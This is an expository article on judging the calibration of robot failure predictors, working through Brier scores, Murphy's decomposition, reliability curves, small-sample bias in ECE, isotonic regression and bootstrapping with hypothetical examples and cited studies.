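# Calibration of failure predictors in robot learning: Brier scores and reliability curves on untouched evaluation data

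## What it means for a robot's failure forecast to be calibrated

A robot's failure forecast is the chance, from 0 to 1, that its current attempt at a task will fail. Forecasts are calibrated when they match how often the attempts fail. For example, about 30% of all attempts with a forecast of 0.3 should fail. Between 1950 and the 1970s, meteorologists worked out much of the theory for rain forecasts. Since 2025, robotics researchers have used it to judge failure forecasts for robot arms that set cups on tables and fold towels.

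The controller of such an arm is a policy, a learned function that turns camera images, the robot's state and an instruction into actions. Most of the recent studies deal with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies built on a model pretrained on images and text. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy, and it is labelled either a failure (Y = 1) or a success (Y = 0). In LIBERO, the family of simulated manipulation tasks that most of these studies use, a rollout counts as a failure if the task is incomplete when time runs out, so the label doesn't distinguish an arm that knocked the object away in the first second from one that finished a centimetre from the goal.

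A failure predictor uses information from before or during a rollout, such as camera images or the policy's internal activations, to compute a score. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines such a score for every step of a rollout and states that it need not be a probability. A higher score usually signals failure, so an alarm needs only a threshold. A score meant as a probability must also match how often rollouts fail, so about 70% of those scored 0.7 should fail.

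### Two predictors, one hundred rollouts

In a hypothetical set of 100 rollouts, 20 fail, so the base rate of failure is 0.2. Predictor A is the constant predictor, the reference forecast that outputs this base rate for every rollout. Predictor B outputs 0.1 on 80 rollouts, of which 8 fail, and 0.9 on the other 20, of which 12 fail.

Calibration is the condition

P(Y = 1 | stated probability = p) = p, for every p that the predictor outputs.

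*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) states the same condition in terms of success, so that a robot should complete 80% of the trials on which its confidence is 80%. Predictor A meets the condition exactly. Predictor B meets it when it forecasts a failure probability of 0.1, since 8 of those 80 rollouts fail, but violates it when it forecasts 0.9, since 60% of those rollouts fail.

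Calibration describes groups of rollouts that share a forecast, not individual rollouts. If all 8 failures among B's 80 low-risk rollouts began with the target object half hidden behind a box visible to the camera, the forecast of 0.1 would still be calibrated, but a predictor that took the box into account would be better.

A probability is more useful to operators than a simple alarm, mainly because they have different things to lose. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended use, in which the robot carries on alone while confidence is high and asks for help when it is low. The right threshold depends on the losses from needless stops and missed failures. Suppose that a needless stop wastes one minute, that a failure left to run wastes three, and that a stop always comes early enough to avoid the loss. If p is the forecast probability of failure, stopping saves time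 on average when (1 − p) × 1 is less than p × 3, or when p exceeds 0.25. With predictor A, the operator never stops the robot and loses 60 minutes over the 100 rollouts. With predictor B, the operator stops 20 rollouts, 8 of them needlessly, misses 8 failures, and loses 8 + 24 = 32 minutes.

A second operator runs a production line on which a needless stop wastes two minutes and a failure only one, so the threshold for stopping is now p = 2/3. B's forecast of 0.9 is above that threshold, so this operator stops the same 20 rollouts. The operator loses 16 minutes to needless stops and 8 to failures in the other rollouts, a total of 24, which is four more than if no rollout had been stopped. If B had forecast the true rate of 0.6 for those 20 rollouts, the operator would have let them run and saved the four minutes. An alarm with a built-in threshold would have applied the same threshold for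 both operators, and neither could have known whether it suited them.

An alarm also changes its meaning with the base rate. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out what an alarm is worth:

P(failure | alarm) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Here π is the base rate, TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of failures that set off the alarm, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of successes that set it off. If B raises an alarm above 0.5, TPR is 12/20 = 0.6 and FPR is 8/80 = 0.1, and 60% of alarms are correct. On easier tasks where only 5% of rollouts fail, the same predictor with the same two rates would be correct in only 24% of its alarms. The same shift also harms the calibration of its probabilities. Calibration therefore depends on the predictor, the policy and the mix of tasks, and an engineer who changes any of these has to measure it again.

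### The Brier score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − Yᵢ)².

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For predictor A, each of the 20 failures contributes (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and each of the 80 successes contributes 0.04, so its score is 16/100 = 0.16. For predictor B, the squared errors sum to 8 × 0.81 + 72 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81 = 13.8, so its score is 0.138, which is better than A's even though B is miscalibrated.

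Some predictors in robot papers forecast failure and others forecast success. The choice doesn't change the Brier score, because replacing p by 1 − p and Y by 1 − Y only flips the sign of p − Y, which is then squared. Researchers can also compute the score at each moment of a rollout, using the forecast made at that moment and the rollout's final outcome.

The Brier score comes from the U.S. Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from issuing whatever forecast earned the best score instead of the one they believed. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern value. In his worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions and the forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 in the modern form. He also showed that a forecaster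 who must give the same probability every time scores best by giving the base rate. With base rate q, that constant forecast scores q(1 − q) in the modern form, and any other constant c scores q(1 − q) + (c − q)². Brier's forecaster has to estimate q from past records, and guessing 0.2 when the true share was 0.3 raised the score in his version from 0.42 to 0.44.

Brier wanted what is now called a proper scoring rule. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) defines a rule as proper if stating the true probability minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other stated probability does as well. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Winkler and Murphy gave essentially the same definition in 1968 and listed the Brier score among their examples.

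The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If a rollout fails with true probability π and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = (p − π)² + π(1 − π).

The last term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only at p = π, so the expected score is lowest there. On the 20 rollouts where predictor B outputs 0.9 and 60% fail, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33 per rollout, whereas a forecast of 0.6 would have scored 0.24. Expected absolute error, by contrast, is π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p. This is linear in p, so with π = 0.6 a forecaster minimizes it by predicting failure with certainty. Brier had this temptation in mind when he wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

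The Brier score also measures an operator's losses across all thresholds for stopping the robot. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) sets out the general result that proper scores for yes-or-no outcomes are weighted sums of the losses from simple threshold decisions. Here, an operator stops the robot whenever p is above t, and loses t for a needless stop and 1 − t for a missed failure. The total loss is the integral over t from 0 to 1, with a constant weight of 2. For a rollout that fails, this is twice the integral of 1 − t from p to 1, which is (1 − p)². For a rollout that succeeds, it is p². These are the Brier scores for the two outcomes, so the Brier score weights all thresholds equally and covers every possible ratio of the two losses.

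In the example, the better predictor depends on the operator's threshold, so an average over all operators can mislead a particular one. Relying on predictor B leads to lower losses than relying on A for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6, higher losses between 0.6 and 0.9, and equal losses below 0.1 and above 0.9. The operator with a threshold of 2/3 is therefore right to prefer A until someone corrects B's upper forecast.

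### Where the score comes from: Murphy's decomposition

A single Brier score mixes two faults, wrong numbers and weak information. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated them. Group the rollouts by forecast, and let group k have nₖ rollouts, forecast pₖ and observed failure rate oₖ. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)²,

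resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − q)²,

uncertainty = q(1 − q).

Reliability is the squared gap between the forecast and observed failure rates, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' failure rates are from the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on the rollouts, so no predictor can change it.

For predictor B, reliability is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.018, and resolution is 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.040. Uncertainty is 0.160, so the Brier score is 0.018 − 0.040 + 0.160 = 0.138, as before. Predictor A has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.160. B's poor calibration adds 0.018 to its score, but separating risky rollouts from safe ones subtracts 0.040, which makes its score 0.022 lower, and therefore better, than A's.

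Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets the same terms by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts: the original ones, a recalibrated set that replaces each forecast with the observed rate of its group, and the constant base rate. In the example, these score 0.138, 0.120 and 0.160. Reliability is the first score minus the second, 0.018, which is the improvement from recalibration, here from changing 0.9 to 0.6. Resolution is the third minus the second, 0.040, which is the improvement of the recalibrated forecasts over having no predictor and always forecasting the base rate. The terms add up exactly if the rollouts in a group share one forecast. Siegert notes that a remainder can appear if a researcher has to group different forecasts together.

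Recent robot papers tend to use a version with two terms. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, write the Brier score as

E[(F − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)],

where F is the forecast and η the true rate of the predicted outcome among rollouts with that forecast. They name the first term calibration and the second accuracy. For predictor B the first is the familiar 0.018. The second is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.120, and the two again make 0.138. "Accuracy" is an awkward name for it, since the term shrinks as the predictor improves. It is small when each group of rollouts has nearly the same outcome throughout, and large when the groups remain mixed.

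The two versions agree because the second term equals uncertainty minus resolution, 0.160 − 0.040. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) makes this link explicit, but calls the second term refinement and Murphy's resolution sharpness. Papers also differ on the origin of the two-term split. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues base their two terms on Murphy, while *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* cites Sanders (1963) for the same split. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, later extended the split from the Brier score to proper scores in general.

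*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out that recalibration after training can reduce only the reliability term. Changing B's 0.9 to 0.6 lowers its Brier score to 0.120, and no further relabelling of its two outputs will lower it on these rollouts. Improving it further requires better sensors or a different failure score that keeps more of the information in the camera images and the policy's activations. Even the 0.120 is optimistic, because the value 0.6 was computed from the same 20 rollouts used to evaluate it. With so few rollouts, the observed failure rate has a standard error of about 0.11.

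Comparisons of Brier scores across papers usually give too little attention to uncertainty. If 5% of rollouts fail, the constant predictor scores 0.0475, far below B's 0.138, even though it cannot distinguish failures from successes. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the constant predictor's score on the same rollouts.

Comparing a predictor with the overall average can still overstate its skill. Siegert warns that this average is often a poor reference when the data contain an obvious pattern that a fallback forecast could use. In weather the pattern may be a trend or a season, and in robot benchmarks the natural candidate is the task. Suppose that B's 80 low-risk rollouts all came from an easy task and the other 20 from a hard one. A forecast that always gave 0.1 for the easy task and 0.6 for the hard one would match the repaired B exactly, without using any observations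 of the robot.

### ECE, log loss and AUROC

Three other measures turn up beside the Brier score in these studies. The commonest is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between forecast and observed rate, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |pₖ − oₖ|.

When forecasts take many values, researchers first sort them into bins, and the ECE depends partly on the bins they choose. The ECE is 0 for predictor A and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for predictor B. Zollo and Zemel also report a version that squares the gaps and takes the root of their average. For B that gives about 0.134, the square root of the reliability term, so readers have to check which version each paper uses before comparing values.

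ECE does not measure discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate rollouts that fail from rollouts that succeed. Predictor A and the repaired B both have an ECE of 0, though A is useless for choosing which rollouts to stop. ECE is also not a proper score, because a forecaster with B's information could ignore it and output the base rate every time without getting a worse ECE. Brier wrote in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because it also matters how often the forecaster uses the extreme classes.

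Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is the average of −log p over failures and −log(1 − p) over successes. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. As Zollo and Zemel point out, the Brier penalty for one trial never exceeds 1, while the log penalty grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty. With natural logarithms, A scores 0.500 and B 0.457. If B had output 1.0 instead of 0.9, its Brier score would have risen to 0.152, still better than A's, but its log loss would have been infinite because 8 of the rollouts given that forecast succeeded. Such a severe penalty may suit a robot working near people or fragile goods. However, a handful of rollouts can dominate the average, and the average alone doesn't show whether a few forecasts were terrible or many were mediocre.

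AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. Predictor A gives every rollout the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. Predictor B's rollouts form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one failed and one successful rollout. The failed rollout scores higher in 864 pairs and ties in 672, so B's AUROC is (864 + 336)/1,600 = 0.75.

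AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure miscalibration, however large. If B output 0.001 and 0.002 instead of 0.1 and 0.9, its AUROC would stay at 0.75, but its Brier score would rise to about 0.199, well above that of the constant predictor. An operator who treated B's new outputs as failure probabilities would hardly ever stop the robot.

| | A: always 0.2 | B: 0.1 or 0.9 | B with 0.9 moved to 0.6 |
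|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.120 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.500 | 0.457 | 0.395 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The contrast between A and B also appears in real data, with nearly the same numbers. Huang and colleagues forecast success for a VLA called π0.5 on three LIBERO task suites, and compared their method with a predictor that gave every rollout the same average success rate. That constant predictor had an ECE of 0.017, a Brier score of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.5. Their own method had a worse ECE, 0.062, but a better Brier score, 0.068, and a better AUROC, 0.876. A's ECE is zero, while the constant predictor's was slightly higher, probably because Huang and colleagues took the average from one set of rollouts and scored it on another, where the success rate may have differed.

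## How to draw and read a reliability curve from few trials

A reliability curve plots the forecast probability of failure on the horizontal axis and the observed failure frequency on the vertical axis. Unlike ECE, it shows where the two differ and in which direction. If a predictor is calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling error. That error is large in robot studies, which often have only about 50 trials per task, so the hard part of reading a curve is telling miscalibration from sampling error.

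### Drawing the curve

A researcher takes one forecast and one outcome from each rollout, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the rollouts by forecast.
2. Divide them into bins, either of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) or of equal count.
3. For each bin, plot the mean forecast against the share of rollouts that failed.
4. Write the number of rollouts next to each point, or draw a histogram of the forecasts below the plot.

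Predictor B from the 100-rollout example has a point at (0.1, 0.1) with 80 rollouts and a point at (0.9, 0.6) with 20. The constant predictor A has a single point at (0.2, 0.2).

Equal-width bins are the older practice in meteorology. *Probability Verification*, a web page from the US weather agency NOAA, uses ten bins with midpoints at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Some researchers plot each bin at its midpoint instead of its mean forecast, which can make calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated. If every forecast in the lowest bin is 0.01 and 1% of those rollouts fail, a point drawn at the midpoint of 0.05 lies 0.04 below the diagonal.

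Equal-width bins work poorly for robot data when the policy is good. Most predicted failure probabilities are then low, so the lowest bins hold nearly all the rollouts and the upper bins may hold two or three each. Equal-count bins each hold a similar number of rollouts, but the top bin may stretch from 0.3 to 0.95 and mix very different forecasts. Zollo and Zemel use 12 equal-count bins for the 500 rollouts of each LIBERO suite, or about 42 rollouts per bin.

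The choice of bins can drastically change a reliability curve. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different curves. Equal-count bins don't solve the problem, mainly because several forecasts can share the value at the boundary between two bins.

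Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) show in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, an earlier version of the work, that with equal-count bins the estimated curve converges fastest if the number of bins grows as the cube root of the sample size. Using the cube root itself gives about four bins for 50 rollouts and eight for 500. The result only fixes the rate of growth, so six bins for 50 rollouts is also consistent with it, but twenty would be hard to defend.

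### What the shapes mean

The table gives the usual readings, and the last column shows the same forecasts plotted as confidence in success.

| Curve for failure forecasts | Meaning | Curve for success confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below the diagonal | Rollouts fail less often than forecast | Above the diagonal |
| Above the diagonal | Rollouts fail more often than forecast | Below the diagonal |
| Above it at low forecasts, below it at high ones | Forecasts are too extreme | Same shape |
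| Below it at low forecasts, above it at high ones (an S) | Forecasts are too close to the middle | Same shape |
| Flat, at the base rate q | Forecasts vary but carry no information | Flat, at 1 − q |
| One cluster on the diagonal near q | Forecasts hardly vary | One cluster near 1 − q |

The last column follows from replacing p by 1 − p and the observed rate o by 1 − o. This rotates the plot 180° about its centre, so a point below the diagonal moves above it, but an S-shaped curve keeps its shape. "Overconfident" can therefore describe a curve on either side of the diagonal. A robot that overestimates its chance of success has a curve below the diagonal when the axis shows success, and above it when the axis shows failure. Readers should check the axis labels before comparing two papers.

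When a reliability curve crosses the diagonal, the forecasts are usually either too extreme or not extreme enough. If rollouts with a forecast of 0.1 fail 25% of the time and those with a forecast of 0.9 fail 75% of the time, the forecasts are in the right order but too extreme, and moving them towards the middle would correct them. An S-shaped curve means the forecasts are too close to the middle, and moving them towards 0 and 1 would correct them. For seasonal forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a winter pressure pattern, Strommen, MacRae and Christensen (2023) connect a reliability curve with a slope above 1 to what meteorologists informally call underconfidence.

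A flat curve is worse, because no relabelling of the forecasts can separate likely failures from likely successes. Rollouts with a forecast of 0.8 fail as often as those with 0.2, so the best repair is to output the base rate every time, which turns the flat curve into the single cluster on the diagonal. That cluster can be hard to recognise on a plot that doesn't show how many forecasts are in each bin. If 95 of 100 forecasts lie between 0.18 and 0.22 and the other five are scattered, a line drawn through all the bins looks like an ordinary curve with some noise at the right.

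### How far a point can be from the truth

Each point needs an interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. If a share o of n rollouts failed, its ends are

[o + z²/(2n) ± z × √(o(1 − o)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% coverage. It contains the true failure rates from which the observed share lies no more than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error computed at that true rate. The textbook interval, o ± 1.96 × √(o(1 − o)/n), breaks down at the edges. For 0 failures in 10 rollouts it has no width at all, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.28.

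Predictor B forecast 0.9 for 20 rollouts, and 12 of them failed. The 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is about 0.39 to 0.78, so chance alone poorly explains the gap between the forecast of 0.9 and the observed rate of 0.6. However, an engineer who replaces 0.9 with 0.6 could still be off by about 0.2 in either direction. For the other 80 rollouts, 8 of which failed, the interval is about 0.05 to 0.19. It includes the forecast of 0.1 but would also have included forecasts of 0.06 and 0.18.

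With 50 rollouts in ten bins, the intervals are almost useless. A bin with 2 failures in 5 rollouts has an interval from 0.12 to 0.77, which is compatible with most possible forecasts. Estimating a failure rate near 0.3 to within 0.05 takes about 320 rollouts in a single bin. Zollo and Zemel estimate that repeating their simulated study on physical robots would take thousands of runs, which they give as a reason for staying in simulation.

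### Why ECE is too high in small samples

Sampling error moves points off the diagonal in both directions, but ECE counts every gap as positive, so the errors can't cancel between bins. Suppose that five rollouts share a forecast of 0.5 and that each really does fail with probability 0.5. The number of failures is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 1/32, 5/32, 10/32, 10/32, 5/32 and 1/32, and the corresponding gaps are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The expected gap is therefore

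(2 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.1)/32 = 0.1875,

although the calibration is perfect. More bins of the same kind do not help. A set of 50 rollouts in ten such bins has an expected ECE of 0.1875, and so does a set of 5,000 rollouts in a thousand of them. The number of rollouts per bin is what matters:

| Rollouts per bin | Expected ECE, true rate 0.5 | Expected ECE, true rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.118 |
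| 10 | 0.123 | 0.070 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.051 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.033 |

These are the values for a perfectly calibrated predictor. Other values are roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of rollouts in a bin. The bias is largest for good predictors and shrinks once the real gaps are much bigger than the noise, so small samples make good and mediocre predictors look more alike than they are.

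Huang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.158 for 48 real-robot attempts at folding a towel, half of which succeeded. They don't give an interval or the number of bins. Perfectly calibrated forecasts, all close to 0.5, would have produced an average ECE of about 0.19 with ten bins and about 0.12 with five. The reported value is therefore weak evidence of either calibration or miscalibration.

Large bins can hide miscalibration, because errors inside a bin can cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, sampling noise aside, binning never makes the calibration error look larger than it is and may hide nearly all of it. They tested an image classifier on 25,000 images set aside for evaluation. Its root-mean-square calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large. With only 50 rollouts,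 finer bins would mostly add noise.

The Brier score does not have this problem because it is a plain average over rollouts, without bins or absolute values. On untouched data, its expected value is the same for 50 rollouts as for 5,000. Only its components are biased. Noise makes the observed rates in the groups look further from their forecasts, which raises the reliability term, and further from each other, which raises the resolution term by nearly the same amount.

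### Consistency bars

Consistency bars show how far the points on a reliability curve would stray from the diagonal if the forecasts were right, rather than where the true failure rate might be. Bröcker and Smith (2006) proposed them in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, and they work with any binning method. To compute them, a researcher draws a random outcome for each rollout, using its forecast as the probability of failure, and then calculates the failure rate in each bin. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the simulated rates in a bin form its consistency bar, which is drawn around the diagonal.

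For B's 20 rollouts at 0.9, the bar runs from 15 to 20 failures, or from 0.75 to 1. The observed 12 failures are well below it, and a calibrated forecast would produce 12 or fewer only about 4 times in 10,000. For the 80 rollouts at 0.1, the bar runs from 3 to 14 failures, and the observed 8 is near the middle.

A point can fall inside its bar even when the forecasts are poorly calibrated. In a bin of five rollouts with a forecast of 0.5, the bar runs from 0 to 1, so every possible result falls inside it. Even when all the forecasts are correct, a plot with ten independent 95% bars has about a 40% chance that at least one point falls outside its bar. One stray point among ten is therefore little reason for concern unless it is far outside its bar, as B's is.

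### Curves without chosen bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues let the outcomes determine the bins, so the analyst doesn't have to choose them. They use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down, and compute it with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The algorithm orders the rollouts by forecast and starts with each one as its own group, using its outcome as the estimate. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two groups and replaces both estimates with the average outcome of the merged group. It repeats this until the estimates never decrease.

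Here is a hypothetical example with eight rollouts:

| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (1 = failure) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic estimate | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The failure at 0.2 comes before successes at 0.3 and 0.4, so the algorithm pools the three and assigns each an estimated failure probability of 1/3. It pools the rollouts at 0.6 and 0.7 for the same reason. Each flat stretch of the curve acts as a bin, and its height is the observed failure rate there.

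The isotonic estimates also serve as the recalibrated forecasts in Siegert's form of the Brier decomposition. In the example, the original forecasts score 0.200, the isotonic estimates 0.146 and the constant base rate 0.250. Miscalibration is the original score minus the isotonic score, 0.054, and discrimination is the base-rate score minus the isotonic score, 0.104. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus the base-rate score equals the original score exactly, even though all the forecasts differ. For rain forecasts at Niamey, Dimitriadis and colleagues found a miscalibration of 0.066 and a discrimination of 0.044 for the ensemble of the European weather centre, which they describe as world-leading. Its Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast and the 0.206 of a simple statistical forecast.

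In the simulations of the 2020 version, isotonic curves were closer to the true curve than binned ones at every sample size, whether the bins had fixed width or equal counts. The simulated forecasts were independent and calibrated by construction, which suits a method that assumes a rising curve. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that isotonic regression gives suboptimal results if the true curve goes down somewhere. This can happen with a robot if the failure score rises when the arm moves in an unfamiliar way, but the strangest movements are recoveries that usually succeed. An isotonic curve would have a flat stretch there, as *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points out, and it would look the same if the score carried no information in that range.

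Isotonic curves also overfit small samples. The one above reaches 0 at the left and 1 at the right based on only three rollouts. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the fitted estimates always have zero calibration error on the data used to fit them, which is no evidence that they would be calibrated on new rollouts. The miscalibration term is never negative, and with few rollouts it will usually be above zero even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If the forecasts take many different values, the curve's error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many rollouts. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add consistency bands around the diagonal or confidence bands around the curve.

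### Subtracting the bias

Another remedy keeps the bins and corrects the number. Suppose that n of N rollouts share the forecast p and fail with true probability η. The expected squared gap between p and their observed failure rate o is

(p − η)² + η(1 − η)/n.

The last term is pure noise. After weighting by n/N it contributes η(1 − η)/N for each bin, so the total bias grows in proportion to the number of bins. The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took over from meteorology, subtracts an estimate of this noise:

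Σ (n/N) × [(p − o)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1)].

For the bin of five rollouts with a true rate of 0.5, the squared gap and the correction both average 0.05, so the corrected value averages zero, as it should. For predictor B, the group at 0.9 contributes 0.2 × (0.09 − 0.24/19) = 0.0155 and the group at 0.1 contributes 0.8 × (0 − 0.09/79) = −0.0009. The total is 0.0146, compared with 0.018 before the correction.

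Kumar and colleagues prove that with the debiasing correction, the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of the number of bins. On the image data, their debiased estimates were much closer than the uncorrected ones to the error measured on the full set of 7,000 images, especially with many bins or few samples. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) reports the same advantage on synthetic data with a true error of zero.

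The correction is right on average but may be far off in a particular study. It can also return a negative value for a squared error, as it does for predictor A (−0.0016). It needs at least two rollouts in every bin and does not correct for errors that cancel inside a bin. The formula applies to squared gaps. For ordinary ECE, Kumar and colleagues offer a heuristic correction that worked well in their experiments, but they have no proof for it.

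### Fifty rollouts are fifty outcomes

A failure predictor that runs at every step of 50 rollouts, each 200 steps long, produces 10,000 pairs of forecast and outcome. A curve drawn from all of them looks smooth, even though each rollout has only one outcome, which all 200 of its pairs repeat. If 20 of the 50 rollouts fail, treating the pairs as independent gives the failure rate of 0.4 a standard error of 0.005. The correct value is 0.069, about 14 times as large. The forecasts from one rollout may fall in several bins, but the amount of evidence in each bin still depends on how many different rollouts it contains.

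Pooling steps can also shift the curve. In LIBERO, a failed rollout runs until the time limit, while a successful one can end early. Suppose 20% of rollouts fail after 300 steps and the rest succeed after 150. Failed rollouts then supply a third of the steps, so a constant forecast of 0.2, which is perfectly calibrated for rollouts, is plotted against an observed rate of 0.33. Taking one forecast per rollout at a step chosen in advance, such as the first, avoids both problems.

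Wilson intervals and consistency bars assume independent rollouts. Dimitriadis and colleagues attach the same caveat to their bands. For a curve or score built from many steps, the usual answer is the bootstrap, applied to whole rollouts:

1. Within each task, draw as many rollouts as the task has, with replacement. Keep all the steps of each rollout together.
2. Combine the tasks and recompute the curve, the Brier score or any other measure, including the bin edges if they depend on the data.
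3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing within tasks keeps the mix of tasks fixed. If a researcher draws from the whole pool, some samples will contain more towel trials and fewer cup trials than the study did, which adds variation that the design ruled out. Zollo and Zemel draw 2,000 samples of whole rollouts within each suite, but not within each task. Huang and colleagues stratify by task and draw 10,000 samples, but only in an experiment on when to call for expert help. With either method, the interval applies to the tasks in the study. A claim about new tasks would require drawing the tasks at random too, and with only ten of them the interval would usually be much wider.

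The bootstrap is most useful for comparing two predictors on the same rollouts. Predictor B's Brier score is 0.022 better than A's. The standard error of this difference is 0.031, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.08. One hundred rollouts are enough to show that B's forecast of 0.9 is wrong, but not to show that B beats the base rate. The bootstrap works less well for ECE, because resampling adds noise to gaps that are already noisy, so the resampled values tend to be even higher than the original.

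### Pooling tasks can hide miscalibration

Errors can also cancel between tasks. In the following hypothetical study, a predictor is tested on two tasks with 50 rollouts each, and on each task it outputs 0.2 for half the rollouts and 0.6 for the other half.

| Forecast | Cup: failures | Towel: failures | Both tasks: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 of 25 (0.08) | 8 of 25 (0.32) | 10 of 50 (0.20) |
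| 0.6 | 10 of 25 (0.40) | 20 of 25 (0.80) | 30 of 50 (0.60) |

The pooled curve lies on the diagonal and the pooled ECE is 0. On the cup task both points are below the diagonal, on the towel task both are above it, and each task has an ECE of 0.16. An operator who runs only the towel task would see a failure rate of 80% where the predictor forecast 60%. Replacing each forecast with the failure rate observed at that forecast on the same task would lower the Brier score from 0.200 to 0.173, even though the pooled curve shows no miscalibration.

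Separate curves for each task have only 25 rollouts per point, so their Wilson intervals are wide. The intervals for both groups at 0.2 include 0.2, and those for the groups at 0.6 only just exclude 0.6. Comparing each task's mean forecast with its overall failure rate works better here. The mean forecast is 0.4 on both tasks, which lies outside the intervals for both failure rates: 12 of 50 on the cup task (0.14 to 0.37) and 28 of 50 on the towel task (0.42 to 0.69). This is the same as drawing each task's curve with a single bin, which Zollo and Zemel warn can conceal miscalibration at different confidence levels. It would miss a predictor whose forecasts on the towel task were too low for half the rollouts and too high for the other half, so it complements the pooled curve but can't replace it.

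## Why evaluation rollouts must play no part in tuning: a study with a sealed test set

A Brier score or reliability curve is a fair guide to a predictor's performance on future rollouts only if the rollouts used to compute it had no influence on the predictor. The repair of predictor B broke this rule on a small scale, because it was fitted and scored on the same 20 rollouts. Larger studies offer many more chances to break it, and most are harder to notice. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) kept the outcomes of 100 rollouts sealed until all choices were final, and the ranking on those rollouts was the reverse of the ranking on the validation rollouts.

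### Five jobs for labelled rollouts

Labelled rollouts can do five jobs in a study of failure prediction:

1. train the predictor;
2. choose among versions of it, such as different network sizes (validation);
3. fit the map from its score to a probability (recalibration);
4. set an alarm threshold;
5. score the result.

Scoring is the only step that doesn't change the predictor, and the rollouts used for scoring should not be used for anything else. Guarantees on the false-alarm rate also require separate data.

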